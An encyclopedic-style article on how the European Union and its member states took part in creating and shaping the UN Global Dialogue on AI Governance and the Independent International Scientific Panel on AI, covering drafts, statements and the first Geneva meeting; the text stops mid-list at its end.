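# The European Union and its member states in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

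## The UN Dialogue and who speaks for the EU in it

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a United Nations forum in which governments, companies, researchers, technical bodies and civil society discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created it in August 2025. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reports that delegations from 163 countries attended. The Dialogue cannot make rules. Participants compare approaches, and the two ambassadors who chair the meeting summarize the discussion in writing.

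The European Union and several of its 27 member states have been involved in the Dialogue from the beginning. Spain's ambassador to the UN helped broker the resolution that created it, Estonia's ambassador co-chaired the first meeting, and the EU delivered common statements. However, the EU is not a member of the UN. It can speak in the General Assembly but cannot vote, and a Danish diplomat may speak for it on one occasion and a European Commission official on another.

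### From the Global Digital Compact to the founding resolution

The Dialogue goes back to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a larger declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact's fifth objective deals with AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, reproduces the text in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. In it, states committed to assessing where AI is heading, promoting scientific understanding of it, and helping developing countries use and govern it. They also committed to promoting transparency, accountability and human oversight, and to supporting interoperability, which means that different countries' AI rules can work together without being identical.

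Two institutions were to serve these aims: an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Dialogue. The Compact's other AI commitments are less firm. States called on standards organisations to collaborate on interoperable AI standards, and promised to promote AI systems that preserve linguistic and cultural diversity. They encouraged partnerships that would give developing countries access to open models, training data and computing power. They also asked the UN Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to fund this capacity-building.

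The Compact settled little about the two new bodies. The Panel was to have balanced geographic representation and draw on existing research networks. The Dialogue was to be multistakeholder (open to groups outside government) and meet alongside existing UN conferences. The Compact left open the number of experts, how they would be chosen and the form of any outcome. States therefore asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to work out the terms. The President chose the UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, as Digital Watch reported in *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*.

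After several months of negotiations, the UN General Assembly established the Panel and the Dialogue through resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). States adopted this founding resolution without a vote, according to the Assembly's official record. Assembly resolutions bind states only on payments to the UN's budgets, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' guide to the Assembly, so the founding resolution organises a discussion without placing any legal duty on AI companies or governments.

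The resolution also excludes military AI. A June 2025 draft (UN, 2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. In the adopted preamble, the limit applies to the resolution itself and to the activities of both new bodies, which "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". Autonomous weapons are therefore outside the Dialogue's remit. On a plain reading of the text, the Dialogue can still cover civilian AI that affects security, and one of the Panel's working groups covers security.

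### What the Panel and the Dialogue do

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and so do not represent their governments or employers. Under the founding resolution, the Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence, and members must keep those disclosures up to date.

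The Scientific Panel synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must give the Dialogue a summary report each year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it may add thematic briefs. Its two co-chairs also brief the General Assembly in person up to twice a year. The first co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio told the Assembly in June 2026 that the panel had only had time to prepare a preliminary report since its members were appointed in February. The first full annual report is due in 2027, so the governments that met in Geneva worked from the preliminary one.

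The Dialogue takes place once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The founding resolution prescribes a multistakeholder plenary with a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. It lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity between countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
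- the interoperability and compatibility of governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

For the first meeting, the co-chairs grouped these into four thematic clusters, listed on the UN's background page: opportunities and implications; AI divides; safe AI and interoperability; and human rights together with transparency and oversight. The meeting produced a Co-Chairs' Summary, a written record that states do not negotiate. In *UN AI Governance*, the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum that produces summaries and inputs to other UN processes.

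The President of the General Assembly chaired the Dialogue's launch meeting in New York on 25 September 2025. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside ITU's annual AI for Good summit, and the co-chairs issued their Summary in September. The second will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

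States face a harder task in this second round. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". This is the only place where the founding resolution requires governments to seek agreement on the substance of AI governance. The common understandings then go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, which may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's President appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea as co-chairs, so no EU country will chair this part of the process.

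### Co-facilitators and co-chairs

Co-facilitators are ambassadors who broker a text, and their job ends when the text is done. The President of the General Assembly appoints them whenever a resolution calls for consultations under the President's lead. The practice is common well beyond AI. For example, the UN's *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes* lists the ambassadors of Armenia and Rwanda, who lead negotiations on a declaration about pandemics. Co-facilitators hear what delegations want, circulate a draft, collect objections and revise. If consensus emerges, the President can submit the text in the President's own name. If it does not, the Assembly takes a procedural decision instead, which sometimes only asks for more consultations later, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs.

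A co-chair runs a meeting. Under the founding resolution, the co-chairs of each Dialogue choose the main topics and draft the summary. The 2027 co-chairs are also responsible for the common understandings, so their work will be closer to a co-facilitator's.

The resolution does not explicitly require either kind of diplomat to be impartial, but they need to be impartial to do the work. A co-facilitator drafts on behalf of all 193 states, any of which can break the consensus by asking for a vote, and a draft that looked like Spanish policy would soon stop being useful as common ground. Pairing a developed country with a developing one also guards against suspicions of bias. Presidents of the Assembly set similar expectations when they make appointments. In 2016, the President promised "open, transparent and inclusive consultations" in a letter about a meeting on refugees and migrants, as IISD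 reported in *Jordan, Ireland Leading Consultations for Refugee and Migrant HLM* (2016).

Co-chairs have less text to defend, but they choose the topics and which views enter the record. In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij observes that the first two co-chairs had to deliberate carefully to keep all member states on board, even when designing the clusters.

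A diplomat in such a post continues to represent their own country. At the Assembly's June 2026 meeting with the Panel, Estonia's representative first aligned Estonia with the EU's statement, then added points "in my national capacity", and only towards the end described what Estonia had heard as co-chair. The Spanish and Estonian posts gave two EU governments a close view of the process and considerable control over its drafts and agenda, on condition that they did not use the posts to press the EU's case, so it would be a mistake to count them as two extra voices for the EU.

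### An observer with the right to speak

The EU's own position rests on resolution 65/276, *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2011 by 180 votes to none, with two abstentions. Until then, the country holding the EU's rotating presidency had spoken for the Union at the UN. The Treaty of Lisbon, which reformed the EU's institutions in 2009, gave that role to the EU's own representatives, including the European Commission and the EU delegations, which are effectively its embassies. Because the EU is an observer at the UN, these representatives needed new rights in the Assembly.

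Resolution 65/276 lets EU representatives speak early, among the representatives of major groups of states. They may circulate documents directly, reply once per agenda item, and propose amendments orally, although only a member state can have those amendments put to a vote. Serrano de Haro (2012), in *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations*, compared these conditions with those of a UN member speaking for a major group, and called the change a major breakthrough in a forum where national sovereignty still dominates. The EU may not vote, co-sponsor draft resolutions or put forward candidates. It also could not have taken the posts that Spain and Estonia held, because those go to countries' ambassadors.

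At the June 2026 meeting, Uruguay spoke first, on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. Saint Kitts and Nevis followed for the Caribbean Community, then Saudi Arabia for the Arab Group. The EU spoke next, before any state that spoke only for itself. Groups had five minutes each, and individual states had three.

Votes in the General Assembly are counted by member state, and the EU is not counted. When the Assembly approved the Panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, the European allies of the United States voted in favour, the Inquirer reported. The 27 EU members do not always act together. In September 2025, Denmark explained a vote on cooperation with the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security and economic bloc, on behalf of only 26 of them, and the EU's text does not list Hungary (2025).

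### Who delivers the common statements

EU statements about the Panel and the Dialogue have usually been made "on behalf of the European Union and its Member States". Who delivers them has depended on the occasion.

| Date | Occasion | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly adopts the founding resolution, New York | Denmark |
| 25 September 2025 | Launch meeting of the Dialogue, New York | Baiba Braže, foreign minister of Latvia |
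| 8 April 2026 | Informal consultation on the Dialogue, New York | EU Delegation to the UN |
| About 21 April 2026 | Consultation organised by ITU and Switzerland, Geneva | EU delegation |
| 14 May 2026 | Informal session on the themes of the Dialogue, New York | Daphné Barbotte, EU Delegation to the UN |
| 19 June 2026 | General Assembly's meeting with the Panel's co-chairs, New York | Daphné Barbotte, EU Delegation to the UN |
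| 6–7 July 2026 | First Dialogue, Geneva | Roberto Viola, European Commission |

Denmark held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2025. Under the Assembly's practice, it is member states that explain their vote, or their position when there is no vote, so a national diplomat is the natural choice to speak for the EU on the day of an adoption. Speakers from outside the presidency also represent the EU. A month after the adoption, during the Assembly's week of speeches by national leaders, a Latvian minister delivered the EU statement *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025). Diplomats from the EU's own delegations spoke at the preparatory meetings in 2026. In Geneva, Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's department for digital policy, delivered the EU statement *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*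 (2026).

The EU's *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delivered in Geneva by a different speaker, repeats most of the EU's statement of 8 April 2026 word for word. It omits the detailed requests about the programme because the EU had already made them in New York. Barbotte delivered the EU's statement of 14 May 2026 in English, Spanish and French.

Under resolution 65/276, the EU's representatives present positions that the member states have agreed among themselves. Their statements are therefore good evidence of what all 27 governments could accept, but weaker evidence of what any one government most wanted. A statement may omit a subject because of disagreement, lack of time or lack of interest. The published version can also differ from the speech. The EU's written statement of 19 June 2026 contains questions to the Panel that Barbotte, who had five minutes to speak,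 did not read out.

Member states can add their own views, alone or in groups that can include non-EU countries. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, addressed the Dialogue on 6 July 2026, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Highlights Trust-Based AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026). On 19 February 2025, when consultations on the founding resolution were beginning, a Swedish ambassador addressed the co-facilitators on behalf of five Nordic countries. Three of them, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, are EU members, while Iceland and Norway are not. Sweden's UN mission's *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations* (2025) contains the text.

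## Spain's role in negotiating the founding resolution

In a letter of 8 November 2024, Philémon Yang, then President of the General Assembly, appointed Héctor Gómez Hernández, Spain's ambassador to the UN, and Maritza Chan Valverde, Costa Rica's, as the two co-facilitators. They told the other missions in December that Yang had asked them to work closely with member states and to ensure "the meaningful engagement of all ..." (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2024). It was hard to do both, because governments disagreed about how large a part other stakeholders should play.

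Spain and Costa Rica had less than a year to facilitate the negotiations. The Assembly was to adopt the terms during its 79th session, which ended in early September 2025 (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*, 2025). At the first consultation, on 17 January, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (2025), asked for a Dialogue with "a strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to the outcomes.

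The co-facilitators then asked, in a letter dated 31 January, how to choose the Panel's members, what outcomes the Dialogue should achieve, and how governments and others should take part (United Nations, 2025). Companies, organisations and individuals had three minutes each to answer at an online meeting on 18 February. Member states answered the next day.

### What member states asked for in February 2025

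The five Nordic countries wanted a Dialogue that would help participants understand one another's AI policies. According to the text on the website of Sweden's UN mission, they said the Dialogue should not lead to negotiated outcomes. They wanted the Panel to assess the evidence, ideally every year, but not to make policy recommendations.

The Baltic states were more concerned about duplication. In the *Statement by Baltic States during 2nd consultation of the intergovernmental process* (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania proposed placing the Dialogue within an existing forum. They named three: the Internet Governance Forum (the UN's annual meeting on internet policy), ITU's AI for Good summit, and UNESCO's forum on AI ethics. These already attracted many participants from outside government. The Baltic states also wanted both new bodies to pay particular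 attention to the use of AI to manipulate information and interfere in elections.

The Group of 77 instead wanted to model the Panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect a bureau, and independent experts would staff the working groups. The Dialogue would have one track for governments and another for academia, industry and civil society, and it would lead to policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks.

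Both sides had reasonable arguments about outcomes. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business association, made the case for the Nordic position in its comments on the first draft, arguing that non-binding outcomes would let participants exchange practices and lessons "instead of becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text" (ICC, 2025). However, a forum for exchanging experience offers less to a country that has no say elsewhere. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, pointed out that the Dialogue includes more than 100 countries that had largely been left out of AI processes led by bodies such as the G7, the OECD and the EU. This helps explain why the Group of 77 wanted the UN forum to produce results.

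The EU also made a statement on 19 February, and the Baltic states aligned themselves with it, but the text does not seem to be public. In May, at a special meeting of the UN's Economic and Social Council, the EU spoke about AI and development more generally, calling for more scientific evidence, capacity-building, and investment in talent and computing power. The Nordic and Baltic statements are therefore the best evidence of European aims early in the negotiation, although they cover only six of the 27 EU governments.

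### How the drafts changed

On 28 February the co-facilitators issued a short outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Several of its proposals were close to the European requests. A selection committee would oversee open nominations to the Panel, the Dialogue would have "connected" tracks for governments and others, and its outputs would be non-binding. The paper also suggested combining existing meetings.

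The Group of 77 called the paper a good foundation on 14 March but rejected most of these ideas. It argued that the Panel needed political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, so member states should elect the bureau and a selection committee was unnecessary. It wanted governments to lead policy discussions in a track of their own. It also opposed merging the Dialogue with other forums because this could reduce a unique platform to a coordination mechanism.

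Five days later the co-facilitators circulated the zero draft, the first full text of the resolution. It divided the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, which would oversee all the reports. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats shared equally among the UN's regional groups. Governments would therefore vote on most of the members, while the appointed experts would control the scientific work.

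In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), seven civil society organisations and three individuals objected to the zero draft's "government-centric approach". They feared that the elected committee could weaken the experts' findings, since the draft did not explain how the two would work together. Like the Nordic countries, they also opposed negotiated intergovernmental outcomes. The final resolution matches two of their other requests. Panel members must keep their disclosures of interests up to date, and the first Dialogue took place in Geneva instead of New York, where the zero draft had planned it for September 2025. The signatories thought that civil society from developing countries would face particular risks in New York.

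Member states went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the calendar on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. The first revision followed on 15 May. CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital governance, summarised it in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Under this revision, a committee of 20 would now choose a single Panel of 40. The Secretary-General would appoint half of the committee, and a new "Plenary on AI" would elect the other half from member states' nominees. The plenary, a subsidiary of the General Assembly, would also meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work.

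The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, on 4 June, removed both the committee and the plenary. Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend a closed list of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The revision also added a requirement that the Panel's report be "non-prescriptive", which met the Nordic request.

Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called the second revision "a clear regression" because it made the appointments more state-centred and reduced stakeholders' role in the Dialogue. The criticism of the appointments is only partly convincing, because under the earlier text governments would have elected half of the committee and the Panel would have reported to a standing body of governments. The criticism about the Dialogue is stronger, because the first revision had promised multistakeholder thematic discussions,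 whereas the second described only the plenary as multistakeholder. Global Partners Digital also reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support the draft, so the co-facilitators faced objections from both directions.

The third revision of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, dated 24 June, added safeguards for the Panel. It required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the previous draft had only encouraged. UN employees could not serve, and no more than two members could share a nationality.

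The table follows the two provisions that changed most.

| Text | Who chooses the Panel | What follows from the Dialogue, besides a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Nothing further |
| First revision, 15 May | Appointment committee of 20 | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | Assembly, from the Secretary-General's closed list | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
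| Third revision, 24 June | Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | A separate resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | A declaration negotiated by governments |
| Adopted text, 26 August | Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Common understandings agreed by governments |

The fourth revision set the final scope of the military exclusion, extending it from the resolution itself to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. Global Partners Digital had warned in June that such a limit could exclude dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. The Baltic states may have hoped for a narrower exclusion, since they had asked for AI governance rooted in international humanitarian law, which regulates armed conflict. The drafts do not show which delegations asked for the stricter wording.

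### The silence procedure and the fifth revision

On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out the fourth revision as the "final draft" and placed it under silence procedure until 1 p.m. New York time the next day.

A silence procedure tests for consensus without a meeting. The chair circulates a text with a deadline, and if no delegation objects in time, the text counts as agreed. A single objection "breaks silence" and usually sends the text back for more work. The procedure lets governments accept a compromise without openly endorsing it. It also puts pressure on any government that wants changes, because objecting means holding up everyone else. Agreement at this stage is informal, and the General Assembly still has to adopt the resolution.

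A fifth revision had followed the fourth by 1 August, and the public record does not explain why. The UN's calendar and the list of drafts in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) both end with the fourth. Most likely, at least one delegation broke silence, but neither source names one.

The changes between the fourth revision of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities* and the adopted text give some idea of what was still in dispute. Under earlier drafts, the Secretary-General was to give due consideration to Panel nominations from member states and to "other nominations". The fourth revision dropped both references, and the adopted text restored only the one to member states' nominations, alongside the open call. The Group of 77 later listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among its priorities, so it probably welcomed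 the change, though this does not prove that it broke silence. The fourth revision had also replaced the limit of two members per nationality with a limit per affiliation, and the adopted text included both limits.

### How paragraph 8 changed

The other main difference was in paragraph 8, which covers what governments should do with the results of the Dialogue. CADE called this the most significant change from the fourth revision.

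Under the third revision, the President of the General Assembly would have appointed two new co-facilitators to lead consultations on an AI governance resolution, which the Assembly would have adopted before the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, taking account of the first two Dialogues. This was the most ambitious version. The resolution would not have been legally binding, but it would have been a formal decision of the Assembly, which a majority can pass over a minority's objections. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, a clear majority of the Assembly. The plan also differed sharply from the Nordic request for a Dialogue without negotiated outcomes. CADE reported that the plan was contentious in the negotiations.

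The fourth revision replaced the resolution with a declaration "reflecting common understandings on priority areas". Governments would still negotiate the text, now under the co-facilitators of the Compact review. But it would feed into that review, and companies, civil society groups and other stakeholders could endorse it.

The final version is softer again. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the co-chairs of the second Dialogue hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings". Three changes matter here:

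- The word "declaration" has gone, so the common understandings need not take any particular form.
- "Negotiations" became "consultations", which suggests a lighter process, although governments still have to agree.
- Stakeholders can no longer endorse the result. The co-chairs only have to take their contributions into account.

The compromise gave the Group of 77 a process in which governments seek agreement on substance. Countries that had opposed negotiated outcomes could point out that the annual meeting still produces only a summary, and that the common understandings need not become a resolution. Stakeholders lost the most between July and August, because the adopted wording leaves the decision to governments alone. Global Partners Digital had asked governments to avoid outcomes negotiated purely by states.

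### The EU's verdict and Spain's part

Denmark spoke for the EU and its member states when the Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August. It described the process as "tougher than expected" and said the EU was "not entirely satisfied".

The European side had still done fairly well judged against the February statements. The Panel has no plenary of governments and may not prescribe policy. The Dialogue has no separate track for governments, only a high-level segment within a multistakeholder plenary. It meets alongside existing UN events, which partly meets what the Baltic states wanted. The main departure from the Nordic position is paragraph 8.

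The Group of 77 also joined the consensus with reservations. It said that nobody should mistake its considerable flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities. Its first priority was capacity-building, followed by participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and a strong intergovernmental framework. The group got part of what it wanted on each. For example, the resolution includes a paragraph on capacity-building across the UN system, but relies on existing resources and voluntary contributions to support the Panel and the Dialogue.

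Mishra and Manger praised the resolution for its level of detail but wrote that civil society had played a limited role in negotiating it, as it had with the Global Digital Compact. Manger works on AI governance at the German Foreign Office but co-wrote the article in a personal capacity, so it is not a German government position.

The drafts that Spain helped to write show no clear EU line. The elements paper leaned towards European preferences, but the zero draft gave regional groups equal shares of the seats on an elected committee, and the third revision proposed the resolution that the Nordic countries had wanted to avoid. One would expect such shifts from a neutral broker. Spain also wrote the drafts jointly with Costa Rica, and they do not show which ambassador suggested what. The text that reached the Assembly was formally the President's, according to the UN General Assembly's record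 of the draft, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

Spain deserves credit mainly for the agreement itself. The two ambassadors who co-facilitated the negotiations turned a draft that the Group of 77 could not support in June into one that it joined in August. The Group, which had rejected several of their proposals, thanked both ambassadors for their "steady guidance", though such thanks are customary. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, described their leadership as "key to reaching the consensus", but a government's praise for its own diplomat is weak evidence.

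### The launch meeting

More senior politicians took part in the Dialogue's launch in New York on 25 September 2025. UN News' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025) listed Spanish prime minister Pedro Sánchez, Costa Rican foreign minister Arnoldo André Tinoco, the Secretary-General and the President of the General Assembly among the opening speakers.

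Baiba Braže, Latvia's foreign minister, welcomed the launch on behalf of the EU and thanked Spain and Costa Rica for steering the process. She did not mention the dissatisfaction Denmark had expressed a month earlier. Her main request was that the Panel, for which the Secretary-General was about to seek candidates, include both AI experts and people who could assess the technology's social, legal, ethical, cultural and economic effects.

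Braže also called for the broad involvement of UN agencies, to keep their work coherent and "prevent duplication of efforts". Latvia had raised the same concern on behalf of the Baltic states in February. By September the Dialogue existed as a separate forum, so the EU now asked the UN to use its agencies' existing expertise in selecting the Panel, organising the Dialogues and running the secretariat. At the launch, the Group of 77 instead prioritised "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" that would respond to the needs of developing countries.

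After the co-facilitation ended, Spain could promote its own plans. In *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez*, Sánchez (2025) offered to host the Panel's first meeting, without announcing any change to the terms the Assembly had agreed. He also mentioned a voluntary Spanish contribution of €3 million and the choice of Valencia as the seat of a UN centre, which La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the "AI for Humanity Lab".

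Sánchez's speech was broader than the resolution. He listed autonomous weapons among the risks of AI, although the Dialogue is not allowed to discuss military uses. He also compared the new effort to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. That agency inspects nuclear sites under binding agreements with states, powers the Dialogue does not have. In the negotiations Spain had just led, governments could not even agree to prepare a separate resolution on AI governance.

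## How the EU wants the Dialogue to be run

The founding resolution set the main elements of the Dialogue but left its programme to the co-chairs. For the first meeting, the President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, appointed Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador as co-chairs. The EU therefore addressed its procedural requests in spring 2026 to two ambassadors, one of whom represented an EU member state.

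### Estonia as co-chair

The co-chairs had worked for 248 days when the meeting opened, by Tammsaar's count. From January 2026, they held thematic, regional and online consultations with governments and other groups. The South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) notes that they sent stakeholders a letter on 18 March asking for their priorities and proposals.

ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, while most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July.

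In his opening speech, which appears in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Tammsaar set a modest objective, "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them". He said participants should also look for areas of convergence and collect good practices. He hoped for a "San Francisco moment" for AI, an allusion to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter. Because the Dialogue ends with a summary rather than a binding treaty like the Charter, the comparison makes more sense as a hope for later meetings.

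He was more practical with journalists that day. According to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, he wanted to reduce the fragmentation of AI governance and bring in the more than 100 countries that had recently had no part in it. The EU also wanted less fragmentation, but Tammsaar was not necessarily promoting EU policy. The EU criticised the draft programme that he and López had written.

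Estonia did gain visibility from the post. Its president, Alar Karis, was the first guest in the thematic discussion on opportunities, where he described how Estonia trains teachers and pupils to use AI. According to the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, Karis said Estonians wanted to use the technology wisely and did not need to be first. Tammsaar presented the same idea as a measure of success in his closing speech.

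### What the EU asked for

The EU made its requests in statements on 8 April, around 21 April and on 14 May. It also promised a written submission by the end of April, when the UN's call for inputs closed. That submission does not seem to be public, so the 14 May statement is the most detailed account of what the EU wanted.

The EU's main concern was the format. It wanted interactive sessions rather than a traditional UN plenary, where delegates read prepared statements and rarely respond to each other. It thought that exchanging practical experience would lead to concrete proposals and new partnerships. In May the EU added that speakers should ask the audience for advice on specific problems, and that sessions should bring "supply" and "demand" together, which presumably meant introducing people who have useful tools or expertise to those who need them.

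Some civil society groups wanted much the same. In Global Partners Digital's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026), six organisations asked for direct exchange between governments and others instead of "one-way speech delivery formats".

The EU also wanted stakeholders to organise and run some of the sessions. It asked for a mix of groups in each one, so that companies, academics and activists would talk to each other.

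The EU suggested two ways to continue discussions during the ten months between the first two Dialogues. Participants in a thematic discussion could carry it on in an informal, self-run group, which people who had missed the session could also join. There would also be regular consultations on the main themes, open to all states and stakeholders.

The EU wanted the Co-Chairs' Summary to record disagreement as well as agreement and to collect good practices. It also favoured an analysis of where international frameworks were incomplete or inadequate, with a proposed agenda for the months between meetings, so that later discussions could build on earlier ones. This would have been a sensitive document to write, even without negotiation, because governments disagree about whether existing rules are adequate.

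The EU's most ambitious request was for a follow-up mechanism. In both April statements, it asked for the Dialogue to track the implementation of "agreed principles", so that human rights commitments made in Geneva would lead to "measurable accountability at national level". But governments were not due to agree on any principles in Geneva. The EU may have been thinking of commitments that states had already made, such as those in the Global Digital Compact, but it did not say so. By 14 May it had stopped asking for tracking and spoke only of follow-up discussions.

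### Did the programme change?

On 8 April the EU complained that the draft programme gave more than a day of a two-day meeting to plenaries and included "duplicative sessions" on interoperable approaches to governance on the first day. The EU favours interoperability, but it asked why the co-chairs had prioritised it over the other three thematic clusters.

The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* fits this description. The table compares the draft's timetable with the UN's final programme. The table counts a day-two session on other governance initiatives as a plenary in both, because the draft called it one.

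| Hours | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by governments | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Presentation of the Panel's report | 1 | 1 |
| Plenaries shared with stakeholders | 5.5 | 4 |
| **All plenaries** | **9** | **8.5** |
| Thematic discussions | 4 | 5 planned, about 6 held |
| Opening and closing ceremonies | 1 | 1.5 |

The EU's arithmetic was right. The draft had seven working hours a day, so nine hours of plenary was more than a day.

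The final programme gave more time to the thematic discussions, and they took even longer in practice. The co-chairs had planned two hours for the first pair and three for the second. The recording in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 2* lasts three hours and five minutes, and the one in *Thematic discussion 3* lasts two hours and 55 minutes. But the discussions ran two at a time, so a one-person delegation could attend only half of them.

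The additional time came mostly from longer days. Plenaries shrank by only half an hour, to 8.5 hours, which is still slightly more than one of the new eight-hour days. The division of time within the plenaries moved away from what the EU wanted. Governments gained an hour for their statements, while the sessions they shared with stakeholders lost an hour and a half.

The complaint about duplication had little effect. The government and multistakeholder segments shared the title "Advancing inclusive and interoperable AI governance approaches" in the draft, and they still shared a title in the final version, "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches", which put more emphasis on benefits. Sessions under this title took three hours on the first day, down from 3.5 in the draft, and another 1.5 hours on the second day. The overlap may have mattered less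 than the EU feared, since governments could use their statements to talk about AI governance in general.

The EU had also suggested a new title for the human rights cluster that included the word "human-centric", but the co-chairs kept the original. Many others commented on the draft, so it is hard to tell which changes, if any, were due to the EU.

### Why the EU wants an independent Panel

The EU wants the Dialogue to start from the Panel's evidence. In his Geneva speech for the EU, Roberto Viola argued that the political debate on AI was moving faster than the research. He said governments were making important decisions based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. A shared account of the facts would help them cooperate and avoid a race to the bottom, in which countries pursue technological advances whatever the consequences.

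This only works if governments trust the Panel. A country that suspects the experts of serving a company or a rival government can dismiss their findings, and the Dialogue then loses its common starting point.

In its statement to the Panel's co-chairs on 19 June, the EU pointed out that many Panel members have ties to major technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest in practice. It also wanted safeguards to keep organisations linked to members out of the Panel's internal deliberations.

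The founding resolution already requires members to disclose their interests. Disclosing a conflict does not settle how to handle it, for example whether someone with a stake in an AI company should help write a chapter on the risks of that company's products. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the people who know the most advanced systems best, because they work for or with the companies that build them.

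The EU also asked how the Panel would consult outside experts without bias and how its report would reflect scientific disagreements between members. It worried that AI was developing too quickly for annual reports, and suggested nine topics for shorter briefs, including cybersecurity and the labour market.

The EU asked what the Panel, whose mandate bars it from prescribing policy, would do when its findings clearly pointed to a need for new governance measures. The Panel could lose the trust of states that disagree if it said such measures were needed, but too much caution might leave governments unsure what its evidence implies.

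### What Geneva delivered

The Co-Chairs' Summary put attendance at over 3,000, with 163 national delegations, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), an account by the EU's diplomatic service, gives a higher figure of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. At the closing ceremony, Tammsaar also cited 4,200, but as the number of people who had registered, which probably explains the difference.

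The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

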